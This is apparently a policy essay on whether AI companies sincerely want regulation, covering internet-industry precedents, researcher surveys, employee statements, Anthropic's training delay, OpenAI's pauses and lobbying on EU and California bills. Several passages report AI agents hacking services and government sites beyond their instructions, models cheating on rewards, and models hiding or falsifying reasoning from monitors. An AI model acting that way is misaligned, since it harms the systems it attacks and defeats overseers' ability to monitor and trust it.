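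*Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?*, a January 2025 paper from ITIF, a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, questions the lesson they drew, arguing that it assumes early regulation would have made social media better. People still disagree about whether platforms should remove more posts or fewer, and Congress has failed for years to agree on a privacy law. Lawmakers in 2005 knew much less and would hardly have done better. This is a good argument against hurrying, but AI companies had to deal with senators who believed the lesson.

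The public was never as hostile to regulation as Barlow was. In April 1997, two months before the Supreme Court struck down the indecency ban, Pew Research Center's *77% Fear Nuclear, Biological Terrorism* (1997) reported that 83% of Americans favoured a law against sending indecent material to children online. In the same poll, 69% said the federal government controlled too much of their daily lives, and they supported the law about as strongly as everyone else.

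Americans' support for regulating the internet depended heavily on how pollsters asked about it. *Whom to Protect And How* (Drew Altman, John Benson and colleagues, 2001) describes a 1999 poll in which only about a third of Americans saw a need for more regulation of the internet industry or of online content in general. But when the pollsters mentioned pornography and bomb-making instructions, 60% favoured restrictions, even if that meant some loss of free speech.

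For AI, a large majority favors more regulation even when the question is general. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 76% of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who used AI every day. The questions in 1999 and 2026 were different, so the gap between a third and three-quarters is only a rough guide.

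Trust probably changed more than the appetite for rules. In the 1999 poll, 65% of Americans thought the internet industry served its customers well and only 7% thought it served them badly. In the 2026 survey, 71% said they did not trust big technology companies at all to develop data centres in society's best interest. Internet companies had enough goodwill to oppose a popular law and stay popular, but AI companies have much less. Meyer suggested that distrust would slow the adoption of AI and that regulation could reduce that distrust. If so, a company might ask for rules because the regulator's credibility would make people trust the company more.

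The government may not have much credibility to lend, though. In the 2026 survey, 59% did not trust it at all on data centres either, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. This may be why independent standards are so popular, with 86% support in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

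### When Google asked for a law

The internet industry had changed by the time Google began to lobby. In 2006 Vinton Cerf, the internet designer whom telephone engineers had turned down in 1975, was a Google vice president asking Congress to restrain the telephone companies. In *Testimony of Mr. Vinton G. Cerf* (Cerf, 2006), he told senators that around 1994 Americans could choose among scores of internet providers by dialling a different telephone number. By 2006 telephone and cable companies had 99.5% of home broadband customers, and only 53% of Americans could choose between the two.

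Google wanted a law on net neutrality, the principle that companies carrying internet traffic should not block it or favour some senders over others. In the summer of 2005, the Federal Communications Commission removed older rules of this kind from broadband lines. By that November, Google was making its case to Congress with Microsoft's support, according to a post on Google's blog, *Vint Cerf speaks out on net neutrality* (Davidson, 2005).

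In April 2006 the heads of Amazon, eBay, Google, IAC, Microsoft and Yahoo wrote to the House committee in charge of a telecommunications bill, asking for rules that were "both meaningful and readily enforceable" (Bezos, Diller and colleagues, 2006). In June Google asked its users to call their representatives, and *The Debate over Net Neutrality* (McLaughlin, 2006) included the number. The House voted 269 to 152 against the amendment Google supported, and the bill later died in the Senate.

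Each of the six companies had money at stake. Carriers' executives had called Google a free rider and said they intended to charge web companies extra, although Google already paid to connect its servers. In 2005 eBay had bought Skype, whose cheap internet calls competed directly with the telephone companies. One carrier had already blocked a similar service. Amazon, IAC, Microsoft and Yahoo all reached their customers through lines they didn't own, and a carrier could have sold faster delivery to a competitor or kept it for its own services. Cerf accused the carriers of planning to raise rivals' costs, and critics now accuse Anthropic of the same thing.

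Cerf still supported the internet policy of the 1990s. He told the senators that Google "firmly supports" an "unregulatory" approach to the internet, but he argued that this approach had always depended on rules for the telephone lines the internet ran on. Those rules had let customers pick any provider, so new websites didn't need a carrier's approval. Opponents of net neutrality also appealed to this tradition. The National Taxpayers Union's coalition letter, *Coalition Members Urge the House of Representatives to Oppose Net Neutrality*, warned that a government that could dictate price, content and speed would soon find ways to tax the internet.

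Google's campaign for net neutrality is good evidence that an internet builder could ask for a law when circumstances changed, without changing his philosophy much. It's weaker evidence about AI because Google wanted the law to bind the carriers, not itself. The campaign also counts against the idea that companies want regulation once they are few and large. The carriers were both, and they fought net neutrality because it would have cost them money.

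### When Facebook asked for rules on itself

Facebook is a closer comparison. In *The internet needs new rules. Let's start in these four areas* (Los Angeles Times, 2019), Mark Zuckerberg called for new regulation of harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability (the ability to move personal data between services). He wanted regulators to set baselines for prohibited content and every major service to publish quarterly figures on what it removed. He also wanted more countries to adopt rules like Europe's GDPR, with sanctions for companies such as his own.

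Meyer (2019) observed in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet* that Facebook's request to be regulated would have sounded absurd a year earlier. Over that year, Facebook had been through the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of users, and the GDPR had taken effect. Two weeks before the article, a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, had used Facebook to livestream his attack. Zuckerberg's background and Silicon Valley's culture can't have changed much in that year, so circumstances explain his request much better than culture does.

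The company then advertised its position. The Markup's *What Does Facebook Mean When It Says It Supports “Internet Regulations”?* (2021) quotes a think-tank researcher who saw the slogan "supports updated internet regulations" on a key-copying machine in a supermarket. The advertisements said 25 years had passed since the last comprehensive internet regulations. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, replied that there had been no such regulations in 1996, only a telecommunications law.

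By 2021 lawmakers in both parties were threatening Section 230, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg suggests how to tweak tech's liability shield* (2021). That March, Zuckerberg proposed that platforms should keep their immunity for some kinds of unlawful content only if they had adequate systems for finding it. He said the change would apply only to larger platforms, to spare "the next student in a dorm room", as Nextgov's *Democrats and Republicans United in Big Tech Frustration* (2021) reported.

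Facebook stood to gain a good deal from the regulation it proposed. The Markup reviewed its content moderation proposals, which included published standards, appeals and regular statistics, and found that Facebook already did most of what it wanted the law to require. A large competitor might have had to build all of this from scratch. In its own summary, *The Internet Needs New Rules*, Facebook also asked for uniform federal privacy rules to replace the varying state ones, and for lawmakers to recognise the value of personalised advertising, the company's main source of income. Nathalie Maréchal, who studied platform accountability, told The Markup that while everyone discussed users' posts, "We are not talking about the money."

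Senator Mark Warner, who had introduced several bills on large platforms, said Facebook knew how to get a law passed but had done little to help and had kept funding groups that worked to undermine regulation. The Markup also cites a Quartz report that Facebook publicly backed a bill on political advertising while privately lobbying against it.

Facebook's requests resemble the milder requests from AI companies. Facebook's would have turned its existing practices into law, exempted small competitors and set one national standard. Zuckerberg never offered, as Amodei has, to let an official stop him from releasing a product.

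Internet companies also asked for regulation much later in their development than AI companies did. When Facebook asked, it was 15 years old, had more than two billion users and was recovering from a series of scandals. Altman testified less than six months after ChatGPT appeared. Miki Kuusi, who runs the Finnish delivery company Wolt and wants stricter rules for his industry, told Meyer in 2023 that such requests were "about size and scale first and foremost". He complained that competitors gained an advantage by not insuring their couriers as Wolt did. His explanation fits Wolt and Facebook better than it fits OpenAI.

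Someone who holds this view could reply that AI leaders had watched Facebook's troubles and decided to ask for regulation early, while it would still earn them credit. That's plausible for 2023, but neither company size nor the political mood can explain why Altman promised Musk in 2015, before OpenAI existed, to support all regulation.

### One government, several answers

Circumstances explain quite well why a web company in 1996 and an AI company in 2026 would want different things from government. They explain less well why AI companies disagree with each other at the same time. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same Congress, courts and voters, but only Anthropic asked for a law.

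Companies also have their own circumstances, and these can explain the positions of Nvidia, which sells chips, and Meta. In 2019, when Facebook dominated social networking, Mark Zuckerberg wanted other countries to adopt privacy laws like Europe's. In 2025, when Meta was trying to catch up in AI, it refused to sign Europe's voluntary AI code. Zuckerberg ran the company both times, so its changed position in the market is a reasonable explanation for the shift.

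The view that circumstances changed works less well for Anthropic and OpenAI. Both are based in San Francisco, sell frontier models to many of the same customers and need enormous sums from investors. OpenAI has many more consumers and Anthropic depends more on business customers, but it's hard to see why selling to businesses should make a company want a speed limit, and easy to invent a reason why it should do the opposite. If every difference between two companies counts as a circumstance, the view can explain any position a company takes after the fact, and is almost impossible to distinguish from the view that the requests are business strategy.

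This view would be more useful if it made predictions. Based on Facebook's example, it might predict that companies ask for binding rules once they lead their market. Anthropic fits, because it was ahead when Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, but OpenAI doesn't, because it had the world's most popular AI product when Altman argued against government approval in May 2025.

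## Whether AI practitioners believe the risks they cite

If AI builders don't believe their own warnings, fear can't be the reason they ask for regulation. No one can directly observe what a chief executive believes, but pollsters have asked thousands of AI researchers what worries them, and a few companies and employees have given something up because of what they say they fear. Most of the surveyed researchers work at universities and have never asked Congress for anything, so their answers are better evidence about the field than about the frontier companies.

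### The one greatest worry

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% named existential risk, a category covering fears that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) use this result to argue that the field of AI safety concentrates too much on speculative, long-term dangers. They conclude that most researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology.

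The team emailed 99,516 people, picked at random from those who had written AI papers posted to a popular online repository since 2020. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the team analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. About 77% of these respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and a quarter worked in the United States.

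The 3.4% for existential risk looks less striking beside the other answers, because no single worry was common. The team sorted 3,718 written replies into about 50 categories, assigning each reply to at most three. Malicious use was the largest category at 10.6%, while misinformation came to 8.8% and job loss to 7.1%. Alignment and control, or whether AI will do what people want, came to 4.0%, an unspecified fear that AI is unsafe to 1.6%, and people losing power over their own lives to 1.0%. If no reply fell into more than one of them, these last three categories and existential risk together cover 10% of replies, close to the share for malicious use. Some of the replies about malicious use should probably count as well, since a researcher who fears that terrorists will design a virus with AI is worried about one of the four dangers on Amodei's list.

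The respondents were still much more optimistic about AI than the public. About 87% thought that AI's benefits were at least as great as its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. When Britain's statistics office asked the public a similar question in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%.

Researchers' fears also depended on how capable they expected AI to become. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey didn't define the term, which usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. So researchers disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about how capable AI will become, and they have had a lot of new evidence on that question since the summer of 2024.

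### A probability of disaster

An earlier survey seems to contradict the London one. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues got responses from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked respondents to estimate the probability of AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

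The wording affected the answers a good deal. When the question was about extinction caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI, the median rose to 10%. But loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered the different versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the result does suggest that many researchers have no settled estimate and produce one when asked.

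O'Donovan and colleagues object that this kind of survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for people who think about risk in other terms. They also point out, correctly, that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. The London team has a point of view too, since it urges policymakers in its paper to spend less time speculating about future dangers and more on present ones. Each team's best-known result fits what that team already thought was important.

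Two older surveys show that researchers were concerned about AI before ChatGPT. In a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, 36% of 480 researchers who work on language agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In the autumn of 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues got replies from 524 machine-learning researchers, about 17% of those they invited, and 68% said that AI safety deserved a higher priority than it had. When Grace and colleagues asked a similar question in 2023, the figure was 70%.

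### Why the surveys seem to conflict

A researcher can believe that AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry more about something else, so a survey about probabilities and a survey about greatest worries can produce very different results that are both accurate. Suppose that 40 out of 100 researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, but only three of them would name it as their greatest worry, because the others are thinking of the false news stories they saw last week. A pollster who asked for probabilities would report that 40% of researchers see a substantial risk of catastrophe, while one who asked for the greatest worry would report that 3% name catastrophe.

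This reconciles the numbers, but a 1% chance of killing eight billion people still amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A researcher who ranked risks by expected deaths would therefore put extinction ahead of misinformation even at very low odds, and few seem to do so. Perhaps people don't worry in proportion to expected deaths, or perhaps they don't take their own percentages very seriously. If they don't take them seriously, it would be harder to treat the 5% median as the considered judgement of the field.

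Many researchers seem to have both hopes and fears about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, which had a response rate of 8%. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, nearly twice the share among the public, and only 21% saw mainly benefits. Someone in the first group could easily give a 10% chance of disaster in one survey and say in another that the benefits outweigh the risks.

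The surveys also reached different people. Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published in the most competitive venues, while the London sample included scientists from other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study them. Neither sample came close to representing frontier companies. In a survey of 475 members of the main American AI society, published in 2025, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent most of their money on something much closer to pursuing AGI directly.

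In the London survey, researchers who worked in companies were more likely than the rest to say that the public worries too much about AI, and more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7% against 4%). The survey therefore doesn't support the idea that people inside companies in general are more frightened because they see more. But these companies could be anything from a bank to a maker of medical scanners, so the result may not hold for frontier companies, which attract people who already worry about AI and whose staff use models that nobody else has seen.

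### What researchers want from government

Fearing AI is different from wanting it regulated, and researchers' support for regulation is less clear than the industry's letters suggest. In an April 2025 report, the Pew Research Center compared the views of AI experts and the American public. It surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States between August and October 2024, having found them through the programmes of AI conferences. Pew asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Among the experts, 56% answered "not far enough", as did 58% of the public.

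Most experts leaned towards more regulation, at about the same rate as the public, even though 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The question about regulation did not mention extinction, so experts who want rules against deepfakes or biased hiring software would have given the same answer as those who fear losing control of AI. Most experts (53%) also had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

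Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. University researchers may want regulation because they distrust the companies, but that can hardly be the whole reason a chief executive asks for it.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and 825 American adults. The survey asked about AI that could have experiences of its own, such as seeing a colour or feeling pain. Among the public, 66% agreed that governments should regulate such systems immediately. Among the researchers, 41% agreed and 40% disagreed.

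Most of those researchers were open to regulation in principle. 78% rejected the idea that governments should *never* regulate AI with subjective experience, compared with 70% of the public, and 68% thought developers should put safeguards in place now. They objected mainly to timing and to outright bans, which two-thirds of them opposed. Their median estimate of the chance that any AI yet had subjective experience was 1%, so it isn't surprising that many saw no hurry. Each person saw only seven of the 14 policy statements, so the even split rests on roughly 290 researchers. The split is weak evidence about researchers' views on safety tests for frontier models, but it does show that they don't automatically support every AI regulation.

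The table lists the main results by the date on which researchers answered, newest first.

| Answered | Researchers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2024 | 1,013 | Will US regulation of AI go too far or not far enough? | 56% worried more about "not far enough" |
| June–July 2024 | 4,260 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk |
| May 2024 | 582 | Should governments regulate AI with subjective experience now? | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed |
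| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | How probable is human extinction or similar from AI? | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| 2022 | 480 | Could AI plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war? | 36% agreed |
| Autumn 2019 | 524 | Does AI safety deserve more priority? | 68% said more |

All of these researchers answered well before AI agents attacked real companies and government websites in 2026. Some may have changed their minds since then, as Amodei did.

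### What 1,171 employees signed

The employees' statement of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, is more recent and comes from the companies in question. It drew 1,171 signatures. It cites the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research, and warns of "a real risk" that AI will then advance faster than anyone can understand or control it. The signatories say society may therefore need a way to buy time, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

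The request was carefully limited. A researcher who put the chance of disaster at 2% could sign it as easily as one who put it at 50%, because both would like the option of slowing down. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of how large the signers believe the risk is.

The 76 people who added personal comments had a wide range of concerns. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer, wrote that the recent pace had shocked him even after three years of evaluating what AI can do, and that avoiding catastrophe would take much better coordination. Laura Weidinger, also at Google, was more concerned that a "mindless race" would neglect the public interest. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted to show that many people saw a possible need for coordination, and hoped companies would start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

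The signatories were unusually senior. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, OpenAI's chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and several of Anthropic's founders. These people know what the unreleased models can do. They also own shares, and some of them help decide what their companies say in public. The signature of Schulman, Thinking Machines' chief scientist, is a little harder to attribute to business strategy, because his company is one of the smaller ones that David Sacks expects regulation to hurt.

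By Andrew Trask's rough count, about 4% of staff had signed, which implies workforces of somewhat over 5,500 at Anthropic, about 10,600 at OpenAI and a little over 10,000 at Google DeepMind. At least 1,095 of the signatures came from those three companies, so fewer than 80 came from Meta, Thinking Machines and all the others combined. Meta's chief scientist signed, but very few of his colleagues did.

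A petition counts the people who signed but doesn't show why others didn't. They may have disagreed with the statement, never seen it, or disliked signing things. The 4% of staff who signed could be all the worried employees or only a tenth of them, in which case 40% of staff were worried. An outsider can't tell from the statement which figure is closer to the truth.

Signing also carried little risk for many of them, because Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the statement. At Anthropic, where the chief executive signed too, refusing might have been more awkward for an employee than signing. The 199 signatures from Google DeepMind are slightly better evidence of independent belief, since Stan mentions no endorsement from Google. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies took a bigger risk in 2024 when they backed California's SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed.

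Critics responded to the 2026 statement within two days. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the charges: regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China, and asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. The newsletter saw merit in all of them. The last charge is the least fair to ordinary employees, who can't stop their company's training runs, but it applies better to Amodei, who can.

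### Fears about unreleased models

Some employees have said much more alarming things anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in tests.

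The sources gave two technical reasons. First, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when its attempts succeed, also teaches capable models to cheat when cheating earns a higher score. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for observers. If that is right, this usual safety check becomes less reliable as models become more dangerous.

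Some of the employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. There was also a debate about keeping the best models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson rejected that as a solution in itself, telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

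Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but very few out of some 16,000 employees, and not all of them worked at the two companies. "Many employees" could mean 50 or 5,000. People who are alarmed are also more likely to talk to a reporter than people who are content. Unlike the July statement, however, this testimony was unwelcome to management. Several employees said their executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become, and some feared that the executives would choose profit over safety. Anthropic had been a listed company for five days when the story appeared, and staff who were only helping with the marketing would be unlikely to tell Axios that the next product might be unfit to sell.

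VandeHei and Allen reported a week later that Amodei had confirmed part of the story. He wrote that Anthropic had recently pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models and delayed training the next one.

### How much a sacrifice proves

A costly signal of a belief is an action that would be burdensome for someone who did not hold it. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers consider degrees. If studying is harder for less able people, a difficult degree is evidence of ability even when graduates never use what they learned.

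How much an action shows about a person's sincerity depends on how likely an insincere person would be to do the same. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a chief executive believes his own warnings. Suppose also that a believer would have a 60% chance of delaying a new model, and a cynic a 20% chance. After seeing a delay, the observer should raise the estimate to 60 / (60 + 20), or 75%. But if the delay also brought good publicity or fixed a problem that any company would want fixed, a cynic might have a 50% chance of delaying. The estimate would then rise only to 60 / (60 + 50), or about 55%.

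Some of the clearest evidence that practitioners believe the risks they cite comes from individuals. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, and he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later gave up the policy and he kept the shares, but he couldn't have known that when he refused. It's very hard to explain his behaviour unless he believed what he said, though he is only one person, and he was leaving the company.

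### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's most visible sacrifice is delaying pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. It moved the start for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from the teams that advance the frontier. Trask puts that at about 2% of Anthropic's staff, but it is presumably a much larger share of those teams.

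Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, though he conceded that it may not sound like much. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) gives his reasons: the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks in late 2026 would bring about as much progress as twelve weeks in 2025.

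The financial cost of the delay is harder to judge, and Anthropic has not published a figure. The delay doesn't affect revenue from existing models, so Anthropic loses only the extra sales that the next model would have brought in sooner. Its revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year in August, or $7.5 billion every six weeks. If the next model would have raised that by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost about $1.5 billion. The fifth is a guess, and the true cost could be several times larger if customers left for a better model elsewhere. For comparison, the company had just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public.

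Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading can have many causes, and the rise doesn't prove that the delay was good for business. But it makes it difficult to argue that the announcement hurt Amodei that day, and someone who didn't believe in the risks but expected the rise would have been happy to announce a delay too.

Other considerations weaken the signal somewhat. Better security for model weights protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so any company might wait for it. Large training runs also start late for ordinary reasons such as chip delays, and the public has only Anthropic's word that this one would otherwise have started in November. The embedded evaluators could in principle check that.

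On the other side, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. A company that has just caused an accident needs to be seen doing something, whereas Anthropic could have carried on without much criticism. He also said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. If Anthropic did that while a competitor overtook it, that would be much stronger evidence that it believes in the risks than anything it has done so far.

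The new waiting period sets Anthropic back less. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Its researchers can keep working with the previous model, so they lose only the difference between the two. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they lose almost three days of progress in a 14-day wait. They would lose 12 days in the 60-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require. The trial may show whether such a wait is practical, but a company that didn't believe in the risks could also accept a 14-day wait.

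Amodei says Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In the best-known example, Anthropic had an early version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it was afraid of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became widely known. Holding Claude back was probably the most expensive thing Anthropic has ever done for safety, though nobody knew in advance how popular a chatbot would be. The decision also came well before the company had any laws to lobby for.

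### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has paused training twice, both times after its own agents caused trouble. The first pause followed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models also hacked four other services that the company did not name. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company paused only some aspects of training and continued smaller runs.

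*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, as were many other jobs that did not yet meet its new security rules. OpenAI wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures.

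The second pause came in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced it within hours of disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. Its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they found developer keys for government data, and in another they copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had added safeguards, and said it expected to have to pause again.

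Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, which would mean it began around 20 September. According to Condon, however, OpenAI decided to stop on the 25th, so the pause would have lasted less than a week. Even 11 days is only about a quarter of Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's complaint that the pause put it at a disadvantage is plausible, since its rivals kept training.

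These pauses are weaker evidence of belief in the risks than their cost suggests. A company whose agents have just broken into other people's computers has to worry about lawsuits, customers and angry officials. It would have good reason to stop and fix its security even if its leaders thought talk of extinction was nonsense. The pauses do show that OpenAI can stop when it wants to, and that it took these failures seriously.

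Monitoring may be a better sign that OpenAI believes the risks it cites, because the company has to keep paying for it. OpenAI now runs automated checks on its most capable models during training and testing, and estimates that they use about 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. Some of this spending is ordinary self-protection too, but a company that only wanted to look careful could probably spend less.

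Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 23 October OpenAI announced the restart and said it had barred the models from the internet during training. By Radar Digital's dates, training had already been running again for three weeks. A competitor deciding whether to match the pause, or an official deciding how much credit to give OpenAI for it, would have needed to know on 1 October that training had resumed.

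## Whether AI companies support laws that would bind them

OpenAI could end its September pause when it chose, and Anthropic can start training its next model as soon as Amodei is satisfied. Neither company could exempt itself from a law so easily, so its behavior while legislators are writing one is a harder test of whether it wants to be bound.

A company's position on a bill can be a misleading sign of whether it is willing to be regulated. It may support a finished bill after spending months removing the parts it disliked, or oppose one because the bill is badly drafted.

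### OpenAI in Brussels

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their makers must manage risks, keep detailed records and make sure people can oversee the systems. In 2022, while European lawmakers were debating whether general-purpose models belonged in this category, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper. In it, the company argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses.

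OpenAI also objected to an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It thought a separate duty to label such material would be enough. Time published the paper in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked the Senate to introduce licensing. About a week after that testimony, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat two days later.

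The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act gave general-purpose models separate duties instead of treating them as high-risk by default. OpenAI said it supported those duties. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to put more of the burden on the businesses that use the models, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to OpenAI.

Altman could consistently want licences for very dangerous future models and think that rules designed for hiring software fit GPT-3 badly. But no senator had drafted a licensing bill, while the European rules were close to becoming law and would have covered products OpenAI was already selling.

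Once the Act was in force, most of the companies cooperated with it. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice, Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing was a fairly small step, since the Act bound all of them anyway and the code is mainly a convenient way to show compliance.

### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have protected whistleblowers. The bill was meant to prevent extreme harms, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that caused at least $500 million in damage. Early versions would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer for inadequate precautions before anything had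 gone wrong.

Anthropic asked for major changes in July 2024. It wanted to allow lawsuits only if a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, and to let the quality of a company's safety plan count for or against it in court. It also wanted to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. Anthropic argued that the science of AI safety was too young for officials to prescribe methods, and that the threat of liability would push companies to find good ones.

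Wiener accepted many of these changes. The August version dropped the agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous practice, but could seek financial penalties only for actual harm or an imminent threat. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain.

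Anthropic therefore helped to weaken the strictest AI safety bill any American legislature had considered, and cautiously endorsed the weaker version. Its argument for doing so was reasonable in 2024, but it relied on liability, which is least effective at preventing the largest disasters. By November 2026, Amodei wanted officials to be able to stop a training run before any harm occurred, a much stronger power than the one Anthropic had asked Wiener to remove.

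OpenAI opposed even the amended bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision. He also pointed out that companies that left California would still be covered if they did business there.

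Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Musk called the decision tough but supported the bill, which would have covered his own company. That same month, OpenAI backed another California bill, AB 3211, on labelling AI-generated content. OpenAI preferred labelling requirements to heavier obligations in both the EU and California.

Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation. "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it," they added. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign the bill. They warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and help attackers disrupt critical infrastructure, and they thought companies could feasibly test for such dangers.

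The letter is better evidence of independent belief than the 2026 statement, because three of the employers opposed the bill. But the sample is small, and the former employees among the signatories had less to lose.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, even though a smaller model used for something sensitive could be just as dangerous.

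### Two disclosure laws

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's milder replacement. Besides requiring disclosures, it protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. The fine is at most $1 million per violation. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits shortly before they passed the bill.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom that did not name the bill, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked California to treat a company as compliant with state rules if it had signed the European code or an agreement with the federal testing centre. This would have let companies choose a voluntary arrangement instead of the state's requirements. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmony with federal rules, and Meta called it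 a positive step.

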